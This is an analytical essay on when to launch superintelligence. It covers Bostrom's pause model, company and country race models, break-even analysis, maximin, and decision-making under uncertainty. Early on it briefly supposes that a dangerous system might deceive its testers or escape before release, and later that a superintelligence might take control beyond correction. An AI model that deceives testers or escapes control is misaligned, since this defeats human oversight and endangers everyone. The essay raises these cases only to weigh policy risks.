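Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should build the system quickly and then pause, usually for a few months or years, before deploying it fully. In some versions of the model, they should even speed up the early stage so that the most productive period of safety research comes sooner.

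This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured. It also assumes that a finished system is safe to keep and study. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might deceive its testers or escape before anyone decided to release it. If that happened, building the system sooner would also bring the danger sooner. Developers would also have to stop when the system was most valuable to them.

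Tests could help developers decide when to continue. In another version of the model, developers consider seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1 to 99 percent. They test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20 percent. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time.

Such tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They still improve the decision about when to launch, because developers launch sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. This favours rules that base the length of a pause on test results over rules that fix it in advance, provided developers or officials will stop when a system fails.

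### How a pause could go wrong

All these waiting times assume a pause that works as intended. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real one might not:

- It comes too early, achieves little, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help.
- Companies spend their effort on paperwork that leaves the real danger untouched.
- Development moves to less careful countries, or into military programmes that are exempt from the rule.
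- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends.
- The government builds a system of surveillance to enforce the pause and then keeps it.
- Officials extend the pause again and again until it becomes a permanent ban.

Bostrom therefore says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and any measure that changes the date will have other effects. This limits what the numbers can show, although the list of those effects covers only harms. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed attempt to pause could also do some good, such as bringing in more money for safety research.

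Some people's greatest fear about delaying AI is that the halt would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rapidly growing investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably end the boom and begin an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. On this view, the present may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build superintelligence.

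Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable. Grace compares worrying about this to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. There are precedents for a lasting halt, since many countries have banned human cloning with no plan to lift the ban. But governments and companies expect far more profit or military power from AI than cloning ever seemed likely to provide.

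In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch, 910 with a launch at the best moment, and 40 with a permanent ban. Waiting is therefore better unless it has more than about a 24 percent chance of turning into a permanent ban.

If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than a year to life expectancy. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a permanent ban would outweigh that gain. One way to guard against a permanent ban is a development deadline, which limits how late a rule may push the arrival of any new level of AI capability.

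### Whether future generations count

In 2003, Bostrom reached a very different result by counting everyone who might ever live. On that view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1 percent of that time, the same as the expected loss from a 1 percent risk of extinction. A nine-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 100 million.

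The two results are compatible. Bostrom already noted in 2003 that anyone who cares only about people alive today would have to balance safety against speed, because those people need the technology to arrive within their lifetimes.

Most people probably hold a view between these extremes, and even modest concern for the future changes the answer a lot. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. Close to the best date, a longer wait reduces each person's life expectancy only a little and still makes the launch much safer.

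The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that concern for the future supports delaying advanced AI less than advocates of delay believe. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but a superintelligence that replaced humanity might build one whose members have lives worth living. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever enjoys it, can't assume that this future would be worse than a human one. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species.

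If the distant future gives no clear reason for delay, the interests of people alive today become decisive, and many of them would die during the delay. Barnett would still favour delay if AI were more likely than not to kill everyone, but thinks most people have good personal reasons to want AI sooner if the risk is below about 15 percent.

The argument's weak point is that nobody knows much about what such a civilisation would be like. AI systems may have no experiences at all, or may pursue goals that nobody would consider worthwhile. Barnett replies that they might also do better than humans, so this uncertainty isn't a reason to prefer either side. But wrongly keeping control is easier to correct than wrongly giving it up, because people who keep control can still decide later to create AI systems with good lives, and people who have lost it can't take it back. Many people also care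 about humanity's survival for its own sake, and a cost-benefit analysis normally takes such preferences as given.

Barnett's 15 percent figure also depends on the death rate. If the risk falls at 10 percent a year, the simplified case supports an immediate launch at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, but a wait of more than seven years at the actual rate of 0.76 percent.

### Objections to the gamble

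One objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the risk of extinction could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. In the launch-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find those killings monstrous. The 97 percent chance of extinction looks even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because the killings would at least leave survivors who could have descendants.

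Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, which doesn't make a 97 percent risk acceptable. Deliberately killing people may also differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. A shared gamble treats everyone alike, whereas the certain deaths leave a few people with enormous gains and most with nothing.

These replies explain why people recoil more from the second option, but they don't address the point about descendants. Like Jones's calculations, the later versions of the model treat a given chance that everyone dies the same as an equal expected share of deaths, and they can also support launching at a 20 or 30 percent risk.

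Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model counts people's wellbeing but ignores most of their preferences. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many want their grandchildren to grow up or humanity to continue, and some want to keep living in a world they understand.

Bostrom expects people's wishes for their relatives to roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent. This argument covers only relatives who are alive now and doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue.

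Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The demand is reasonable because a launch would endanger billions of people who had no say in it. But people who die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either, so a vote would have to present both the danger of launching and the deaths that would occur during a delay.

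Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy defense. Readers will remember the surgery comparison and the advice to move fast, but if anyone calls this reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one ethical view. Bostrom does state the paper's limits plainly, and philosophers often work out what a single view implies. But he repeats the surgery comparison in his conclusion as the right way to think about superintelligence, and a policymaker could easily miss how much it depends on leaving out future generations.

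In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence could do enormous good and that, if it were safe, more people would die because of a delay. But they believe that a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, including the patients it was supposed to save.

This is mainly a disagreement about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is very high can accept Bostrom's method and still want a long delay. In his table, a person who puts the risk at 95 percent should wait 10 to 31 years unless safety research is extremely fast.

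Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that patients have hopes other than superintelligence. Researchers can pursue gene therapy and cancer vaccines without it, and AI built only for medical research could help them. Doctors could preserve the brains of people who die, in case later medicine can revive them.

If these methods worked, fewer people would die during the wait. Halving the death rate in the simplified case lengthens the best wait from nine to 15 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 11 percent. Bostrom agrees that better treatments for ageing would justify more delay, but doubts that they will lower death rates quickly, because clinical trials take time. Brain preservation is harder to rely on, because nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way and very few people choose it.

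### How rivals change the sum

The calculations so far assume that one decision-maker sets the launch date for everyone. But one country might plan to wait nine years while a rival launches after two. In the simplified case, people would have a 64 percent chance of surviving if both countries waited nine years, compared with 50 percent if they launched today. If the rival launches early but is equally careful, the chance is 56 percent. If the rival is less careful, so that its risk starts at 60 percent instead of 50, the chance falls to 48 percent, and the delay leaves people slightly worse off than launching today.

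#### Competition between companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

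Once there are enough companies, they keep racing to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ten equal companies each value winning at 20 and a catastrophe at −100, and the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Allowing for that risk, winning is worth 14, while each company's expected loss from catastrophe is 30, so all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one company quits, the risk falls only to, say, 29.5 percent. Quitting would reduce that company's expected loss by 0.5, but it would also give up a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 1.4, so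 the company stays in the race.

A rule that slows every company down could therefore benefit the companies, which may be why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. A single company can also help by credibly committing to go slowly, because in the model its competitors then slow down too. This result is more hopeful than the common assumption that rivals will use the time to overtake.

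In a theoretical model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk only when there are many companies. With few companies, it can lower the risk because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. In that case, limiting computing power could make AI more dangerous. Nobody has measured which case the actual industry fits.

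Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems use similar technology. But a company can also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and too few companies may then enter the market. Letting a rival go first offers little protection, however, if the first mistake could kill everyone.

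#### Competition between countries

Abraham and colleagues study a race between two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerating rival finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

The result depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than the cost:

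(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If the cost is small enough, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither accelerated. If the cost is larger, they face a coordination game, in which each wants to be careful as long as the other is too.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Then accelerating alone gains 24. The table gives the results for the United States in a race with China.

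| Choices | US result if c is 10 | US result if c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| US accelerates, China careful | 74 | 44 |
| US careful, China accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the cost is 10, the United States should accelerate whatever China does, but when it is 40, the United States should do what it expects China to do. Even at 40, being careful alone is the worst result for the United States, because the danger comes anyway and China probably wins.

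If the added danger includes human extinction, c could be very large. A country that valued its survival at 1,000 on this scale would face a prisoner's dilemma only if acceleration raised the risk by less than 2.4 percentage points. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore argue that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and countries care most about survival, racing could provoke a war between great powers or lead to a loss of control over the AI. Two countries that understood this would prefer to cooperate if they could trust each other.

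Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the size of the danger. If one government thinks the danger is small, it will accelerate, and the other will have little reason to hold back. Each government also needs a way to check what the other is doing.

In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off and careful development brings larger benefits in the meantime. With the numbers above and a cost of 10, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, careful development has to give each country only about 1.6 more per round than breaking the agreement would for the agreement to hold. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to give 14 more. So an agreement becomes harder to keep as the technology gets closer, which is also when Bostrom expects a pause to do the most good.

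Rivals may also sabotage each other as they race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models this choice for the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in the one-round version each country does best by choosing sabotage. An analysis that counts only lost months of AI progress would leave out the harm from that conflict.

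#### Using a lead

A country or company that is ahead can slow down without being overtaken for as long as its lead lasts. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and, if the talks fail, resume as slowly as the race allows.

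Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also wants a global agreement but worries about what happens without one. A careful company that stops alone and early loses its lead while the systems it can study are still weak. Alexander would have the company keep its lead until just before superintelligence, then spend the months it is ahead on safety research. This is close to Bostrom's advice and depends on the same untested hope that safety research advances fastest at that late stage.

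Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause. One company would stop training more capable models and move its staff to safety research and products, then resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Its only loss in that case would be the part of its lead that it gave up while waiting for their response. But the company would have to judge from unclear evidence whether its rivals were really slowing down, and Irving notes that companies rarely act on such evidence.

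## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launching superintelligence ranges from zero to 31 years, and much of the variation comes from the assumed risk of launching today. Experts' estimates of that risk differ by more than a factor of 100. Some rules are worth adopting under almost any of these estimates, but whether others are worth adopting depends entirely on which estimate is right.

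### What the estimates rest on

The medians of 5 and 10 percent that Jones cites come from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The 5 percent figure covers any way that AI might cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, while the 10 percent figure covers only catastrophes that result from people failing to control AI. The second risk is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the answers are rough.

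The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events a few months or years ahead. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The participants argued for months, but their estimates hardly converged. In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. By the end, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent among the worried and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

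These forecasts all predate the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and the same people might answer differently now. Forecasters in a newer survey would still have no past cases to learn from, so they would have to imagine how a catastrophe might happen, judge how likely each step is, and adjust the result by comparison with earlier technologies. AI researchers know the systems well but have no track record of forecasting their effects on society. Superforecasters have a track record, but only on short-range questions that soon had clear answers.

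Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. The exercise would probably produce better estimates of the damage a particular disaster would cause than of its likelihood. Analysts can count the people and buildings near a bomb, but they still have to guess whether anyone will set it off.

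### Risk and uncertainty

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do when they lack good probabilities. Sunstein is a law professor at Harvard who ran OIRA under President Obama. He distinguishes four situations:

- **Risk.** Regulators know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, such as a 1-in-100,000 chance of death.
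- **Bounded uncertainty.** They know only that the probability lies within some range, such as 1 to 5 percent.
- **Knightian uncertainty.** They know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who separated uncertainty from risk in 1921.
- **Ignorance.** They don't even know what kinds of harm to expect.

The differences between these categories are a matter of degree. A probability range of 1.99 to 2 percent is practically a known risk, while a range of 1 to 99 percent gives almost no information. Research can turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk, which is a reason to wait for more information if waiting is safe.

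Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He also cites John Maynard Keynes, who thought that people who know very little assume the future will resemble the past, trust current prices, and copy what most other people think. Keynes considered all three habits unreliable. Using the median answer from a survey of AI researchers comes close to copying the majority, although the researchers at least know the subject.

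Another shortcut is the principle of insufficient reason, under which people with no information treat all possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is one half. If an analyst splits catastrophe into extinction and a permanent loss of control, it rises to two thirds. Averaging over a range of risks doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the range. Jones's average for the best spending on safety more than doubled when he extended the range to 10 percent instead of 2.

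### Break-even analysis

An analyst who can't say how likely a catastrophe is can use break-even analysis to ask how much a rule would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost. This works best when even the low end of the range of estimates is enough to decide. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is justified even at the lowest estimate. The same reasoning can count against a rule. If a new technology would do $500 million of harm and bring at least $600 million in benefits, regulators shouldn't ban it.

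Suppose an AI safety rule costs the United States $100 billion in total. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million people are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Dividing the cost by that amount shows that the rule's benefits cover its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in 100,000, which is equivalent to preventing 10,000 deaths on average. If the danger is 20 years away, discounting at 3 percent raises the required reduction to about 5 in 100,000, and discounting at 7 percent raises it to about 11 in 100,000.

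People find it hard to judge whether a rule would lower a risk by 3 in 100,000. It is easier to estimate the whole risk and then ask what share of it the rule would have to remove to be worthwhile. The table shows this share for the $100 billion rule and for a rule that delays advanced AI by one year. The calculations leave out discounting and treat a year's delay as being as bad as half a percentage point of extinction risk, as in the earlier example of AI that halves the death rate.

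| Extinction risk without the rule | Share a $100 billion rule must remove | Share a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.015% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 0.38% | 0.8% | more than all of it |
| 0.12% | 2.5% | more than all of it |

Break-even analysis can settle arguments about money much more easily than arguments about time. The worried and the sceptical forecasters could agree on the $100 billion rule, as long as the sceptics thought it would remove a fortieth of the risk, but they could not agree on the delay. For someone who puts the risk at 0.12 percent, a year's delay would lose more lives than it could possibly save, while someone who puts it at 20 percent would accept the delay for a small improvement in safety.

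RAND researchers used this kind of reasoning in an October 2025 report to ask what must be true for precautions against AI disasters to justify their costs. RAND followed it in March 2026 with *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, a break-even study of a $10 billion national research programme. On the figures used here, such a programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 3 in a million.

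The $100 billion rule could also pay for itself without affecting extinction risk at all. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of economic life, because AI agents act quickly inside already complicated and closely connected systems. Each accident might cost from millions to billions of dollars, far short of a catastrophe, but together they could cancel much of the benefit of AI. If the rule prevented $60 billion of ordinary accidents, its effect on extinction risk would have to cover only the remaining $40 billion, and the required reduction in that risk would fall from 3 to about 1.2 in 100,000.

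The weak point of break-even analysis is that someone still has to judge how effective the rule is. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of the available measures as uncertain, and they used a panel of 24 experts to identify the most promising. A rule might even increase the danger. If a rule has a three-in-four chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a one-in-four chance of raising it by the same amount, the average reduction is half that amount. To break even, the amount must therefore be twice as large as it would need to be if the rule were certain to lower the risk.

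Sometimes one choice is close to the best whatever the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from its work on more capable models. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if the danger is high and from 25 to 14 percent if it is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested. Regulators who accepted the model could choose this rule without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

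### Avoiding the worst case

When the range of possible probabilities is too wide for break-even analysis, some people turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein reports an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option leads to either $100 or getting shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second option.

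The usual defence of maximin comes from John Rawls, the political philosopher, who used it in his theory of justice. Rawls didn't think it was a good rule for most decisions. He thought it made sense when three conditions hold:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the amount that maximin guarantees.
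- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006, Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy, under which governments should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold. He added that the threat must be realistic, so that governments don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because nobody could give reliable probabilities for its effects, the harm might be catastrophic, and the cost of cutting emissions seemed manageable.

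Superintelligence fits two of the conditions fairly well. Extinction is clearly an outcome people could hardly accept, and the forecasts give little reason for confidence in any probability. But the condition that people care little about what they would give up holds for few of them. A patient whom a medical discovery might save has much to gain beyond the guaranteed minimum. The condition fits better if a safety rule only postpones the benefits, although some people would die before the benefits arrived.

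Maximin can also fail to give an answer. Without superintelligence, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might still kill everyone, and a superintelligence might have prevented it. The worst outcome is therefore extinction whether or not society builds one. To prefer one option, a regulator has to say that extinction is less likely under it, which brings back the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

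### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. The mildest is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. If people can escape a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they obviously should, and they hardly need a principle to justify it. Sunstein largely accepts this. Real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Anyone who wants to use maximin for such decisions has to drop the condition that people care little about the gains, and then needs a new argument for the rule.

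Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid any chance of a loss. Under maximin, people would have to reject an option with a 99.9999 percent chance of a wonderful life and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible one in favour of an option that is certain to turn out badly, so long as its worst outcome is slightly less terrible. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong because it assumes probabilities that people under Knightian uncertainty don't have. He concedes that it has some force under bounded uncertainty, where regulators might know, for example, that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. An unqualified maximin rule would make them focus on this small risk and ignore everything else.

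Other economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. For example, someone who takes the subway to work must think a terrorist attack there is unlikely. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, applies this argument to catastrophic risks and rejects unquantifiable uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking.

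Phillips-Robins also uses an argument about bets. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a catastrophe happens, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 to get back exactly $1. To avoid such losses, people have to keep their judgements consistent with the laws of probability. A sensible person can decline to bet on the end of the world, but Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker can't, because leaving AI unregulated is also a choice.

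Sunstein replies that a choice can reveal a guess without giving any reason to trust the guess. His two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and an observer could work out probabilities from those choices, but the dogs still face uncertainty. If someone has to draw a ball from an urn without knowing how many are blue, we learn nothing about the contents from their choice.

A government that refuses a $100 billion safety rule is acting as if the rule would lower the risk of extinction by less than 3 in 100,000, whether or not officials have thought about the number. Pointing this out is useful because it makes officials defend the choice, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how much the rule would reduce the risk.

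Sunstein considers the strongest objection to be that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range, such as a 1 to 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and the ordinary tools still work within a modest range. He accepts this, but notes that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them". For AI, the forecasters' range of 0.12 to 20 percent is narrow enough to justify a low-cost rule, but far too wide to show whether a long delay is justified.

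### Balancing the worst case against the best

In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce wellbeing. One of his reasons was the possibility of "miracles", meaning outcomes as good as the worst cases are bad. A technology that might cause a catastrophe might also cure most diseases. A regulator who bans it to avoid the catastrophe also gives up the chance of those cures, and may know no more about the probability of one than the other.

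Sunstein recommends a rough cost-benefit analysis that needs no probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a net loss of up to $10 million. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, because the worst outcome of a ban is zero. But a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, so it makes more sense to allow the technology.

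If the possible loss were the country itself and the possible gain were $10 million, the same reasoning would favour the ban. The regulator has to know roughly how much better or worse each outcome is, because ranking the outcomes wouldn't distinguish these two cases. This can be hard when it means comparing lives with money, though agencies already make that comparison whenever they use the value of a statistical life.

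Maximin could also ruin a society that faces many dangers. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that are 90 percent likely, all of them expensive to prevent. If it followed maximin, it would spend its money on the possible catastrophes, perhaps all of it on the first, and have nothing left to prevent the likely hazards.

Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the best cases are similar, and avoiding the danger doesn't mean giving up too much. The choice between building superintelligence and permanently banning it meets only the first condition. The choice between building it now and after a short delay comes closer to meeting all three, because most of the benefits would still arrive. A long delay falls in between, and Sunstein offers no formula for such cases: "Nothing in decision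 theory can specify that judgment."

He still leans towards caution. If the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if they later prove excessive. This is easier to accept when an excessive precaution costs money than when it leads to deaths.

Sunstein also cites experiments in which people chose rules for sharing out income. Most preferred maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum to either maximising the average alone or making the poorest as well off as possible. A numerical safety limit similarly rules out the worst dangers and leaves the remaining choices to the usual weighing of costs and benefits. But someone still has to estimate a system's danger to know whether it is within the limit.

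### Fat tails and infinite losses

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail even when analysts assign probabilities. Suppose an AI accident has a 1-in-10 chance of costing $1 billion, a 1-in-100 chance of costing $10 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $100 billion, and so on. Each size of accident adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total depends on where the list stops. If each tenfold increase in damage were instead a hundred times less likely, the expected loss would settle at about $111 million, and the analyst could safely ignore the largest accidents. Statisticians say the first list has a fat tail.

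In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that fat tails can make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman had climate change in mind, but the reasoning is general. Let c be future consumption and y its logarithm. In the wellbeing formula that Jones also uses, an extra dollar in the future is worth

c^(−θ) = e^(−θy)

This value rises exponentially as y falls, because an extra dollar means more to someone who is very poor. To decide how much to sacrifice now for the future, people have to average this value over every possible y.

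If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, terrible outcomes become rare so quickly that the average value of an extra dollar is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate gives the curve fatter tails. As outcomes get worse, their probability then shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra dollar grows, so the average is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It seems to imply that people should give up almost everything they have now to be slightly better off in the worst futures.

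He didn't recommend that anyone do so. He pointed out that the answer becomes finite if there is a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, similar to a value of a statistical life for the whole of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit, and nobody knows what it should be.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. In Weitzman's formula, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who felt that way would pay any amount to remove the slightest chance of losing everything, and nobody behaves like that. The tails of the probability distribution also have to be fat enough. People can often learn that things are going badly and change course before the worst happens.

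The first of these replies works well for extinction. A person who dies loses the rest of their life, which is a large but finite loss. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Jones also avoids the infinity this way, by giving death a wellbeing of zero. The reply about changing course works less well, because a superintelligence that took control might leave people no chance to correct the mistake.

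### Tiny probabilities that justify anything

The economist James Broughel objects that arguments from existential risk can justify anything, because however unlikely a disaster is, someone can propose a harm large enough to make up for the low probability. If a catastrophe would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, then lowering its probability by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, that would justify spending $100 billion. Nobody could measure such a reduction or confirm it afterwards, and someone else could demand another $100 billion to prevent a different disaster.

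Broughel's objection is a good reason to distrust calculations that rely on enormous numbers of future people, and Shulman and Thornley leave those people out for similar reasons. The objection is weaker against calculations that count only people alive today. To justify its cost, the $100 billion rule has to lower each American's risk of death by 3 in 100,000. Governments routinely regulate risks of that size, which is about a quarter of the yearly risk of dying in US traffic.

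Vast possible benefits raise the same difficulty. Someone could argue that AI has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving those 10 quadrillion lives from some other disaster, and that any safety rule is therefore too dangerous. If regulators accept such arguments, they will find them both for and against safety rules.

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to keep calculating but to be wary of relying on the numbers alone when a result depends on a low probability of an extreme loss. An agency would also have to explain in words why it believes the danger is real and how the rule would reduce it. It would have trouble doing this for a one-in-a-trillion disaster. Phillips-Robins also opposes ignoring every risk below some fixed probability, because agencies then couldn't consider whether a cheap precaution against a small risk was worthwhile. The US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small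 and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

### Learning before an irreversible step

If regulators can learn how dangerous a technology is before they commit to it, they may not need a good estimate now. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), and Gans, in a 2025 article on learning about the harms of AI, both study how fast to adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Their advice differs because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of the danger comes from.

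In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some industries that have switched can't go back. Society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Suppose people initially see a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, they have a 50 percent chance of finding out each year. After one year with no sign of danger, their estimate falls to about 5 percent, and after three years to 1.4 percent.

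Waiting brings information at no risk, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, people should adopt it more slowly when technical progress is faster. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

Gans assumes instead that people discover harms mainly by using AI. For example, people learned how social media affected teenagers only after teenagers had used it. Under this assumption, a delay postpones both the benefits of AI and the discovery of its harms, so society should generally adopt AI sooner to let regulators respond to problems sooner. The case for early adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong.

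An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. A technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. It is worth 100 if it is safe, and causes a loss of 500 if it is dangerous and people launch it fully. Waiting a year reduces the value of a safe technology by 5. A small trial during that year recovers 1 of those 5 if the technology is safe, and normally causes a loss of only 10 if it is dangerous. The table gives the average result of each choice.

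| Choice | Danger shows up without use | Danger shows up only in use, and a trial limits the harm | Danger shows up only in use, and a trial can cause the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year without using it, then decide | 85.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Run a small trial for a year, then decide | 85.4 | 85.4 | 36.4 |

Launching now has an average gain of 40, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it is a poor choice whenever people can learn about the danger safely. If they can discover the danger without using the technology, they should wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman advise. If the danger appears only in use and a trial limits the harm, a trial is far better than launching now, which is in turn better than waiting. This supports Gans's advice to start using the technology, though on a small scale.

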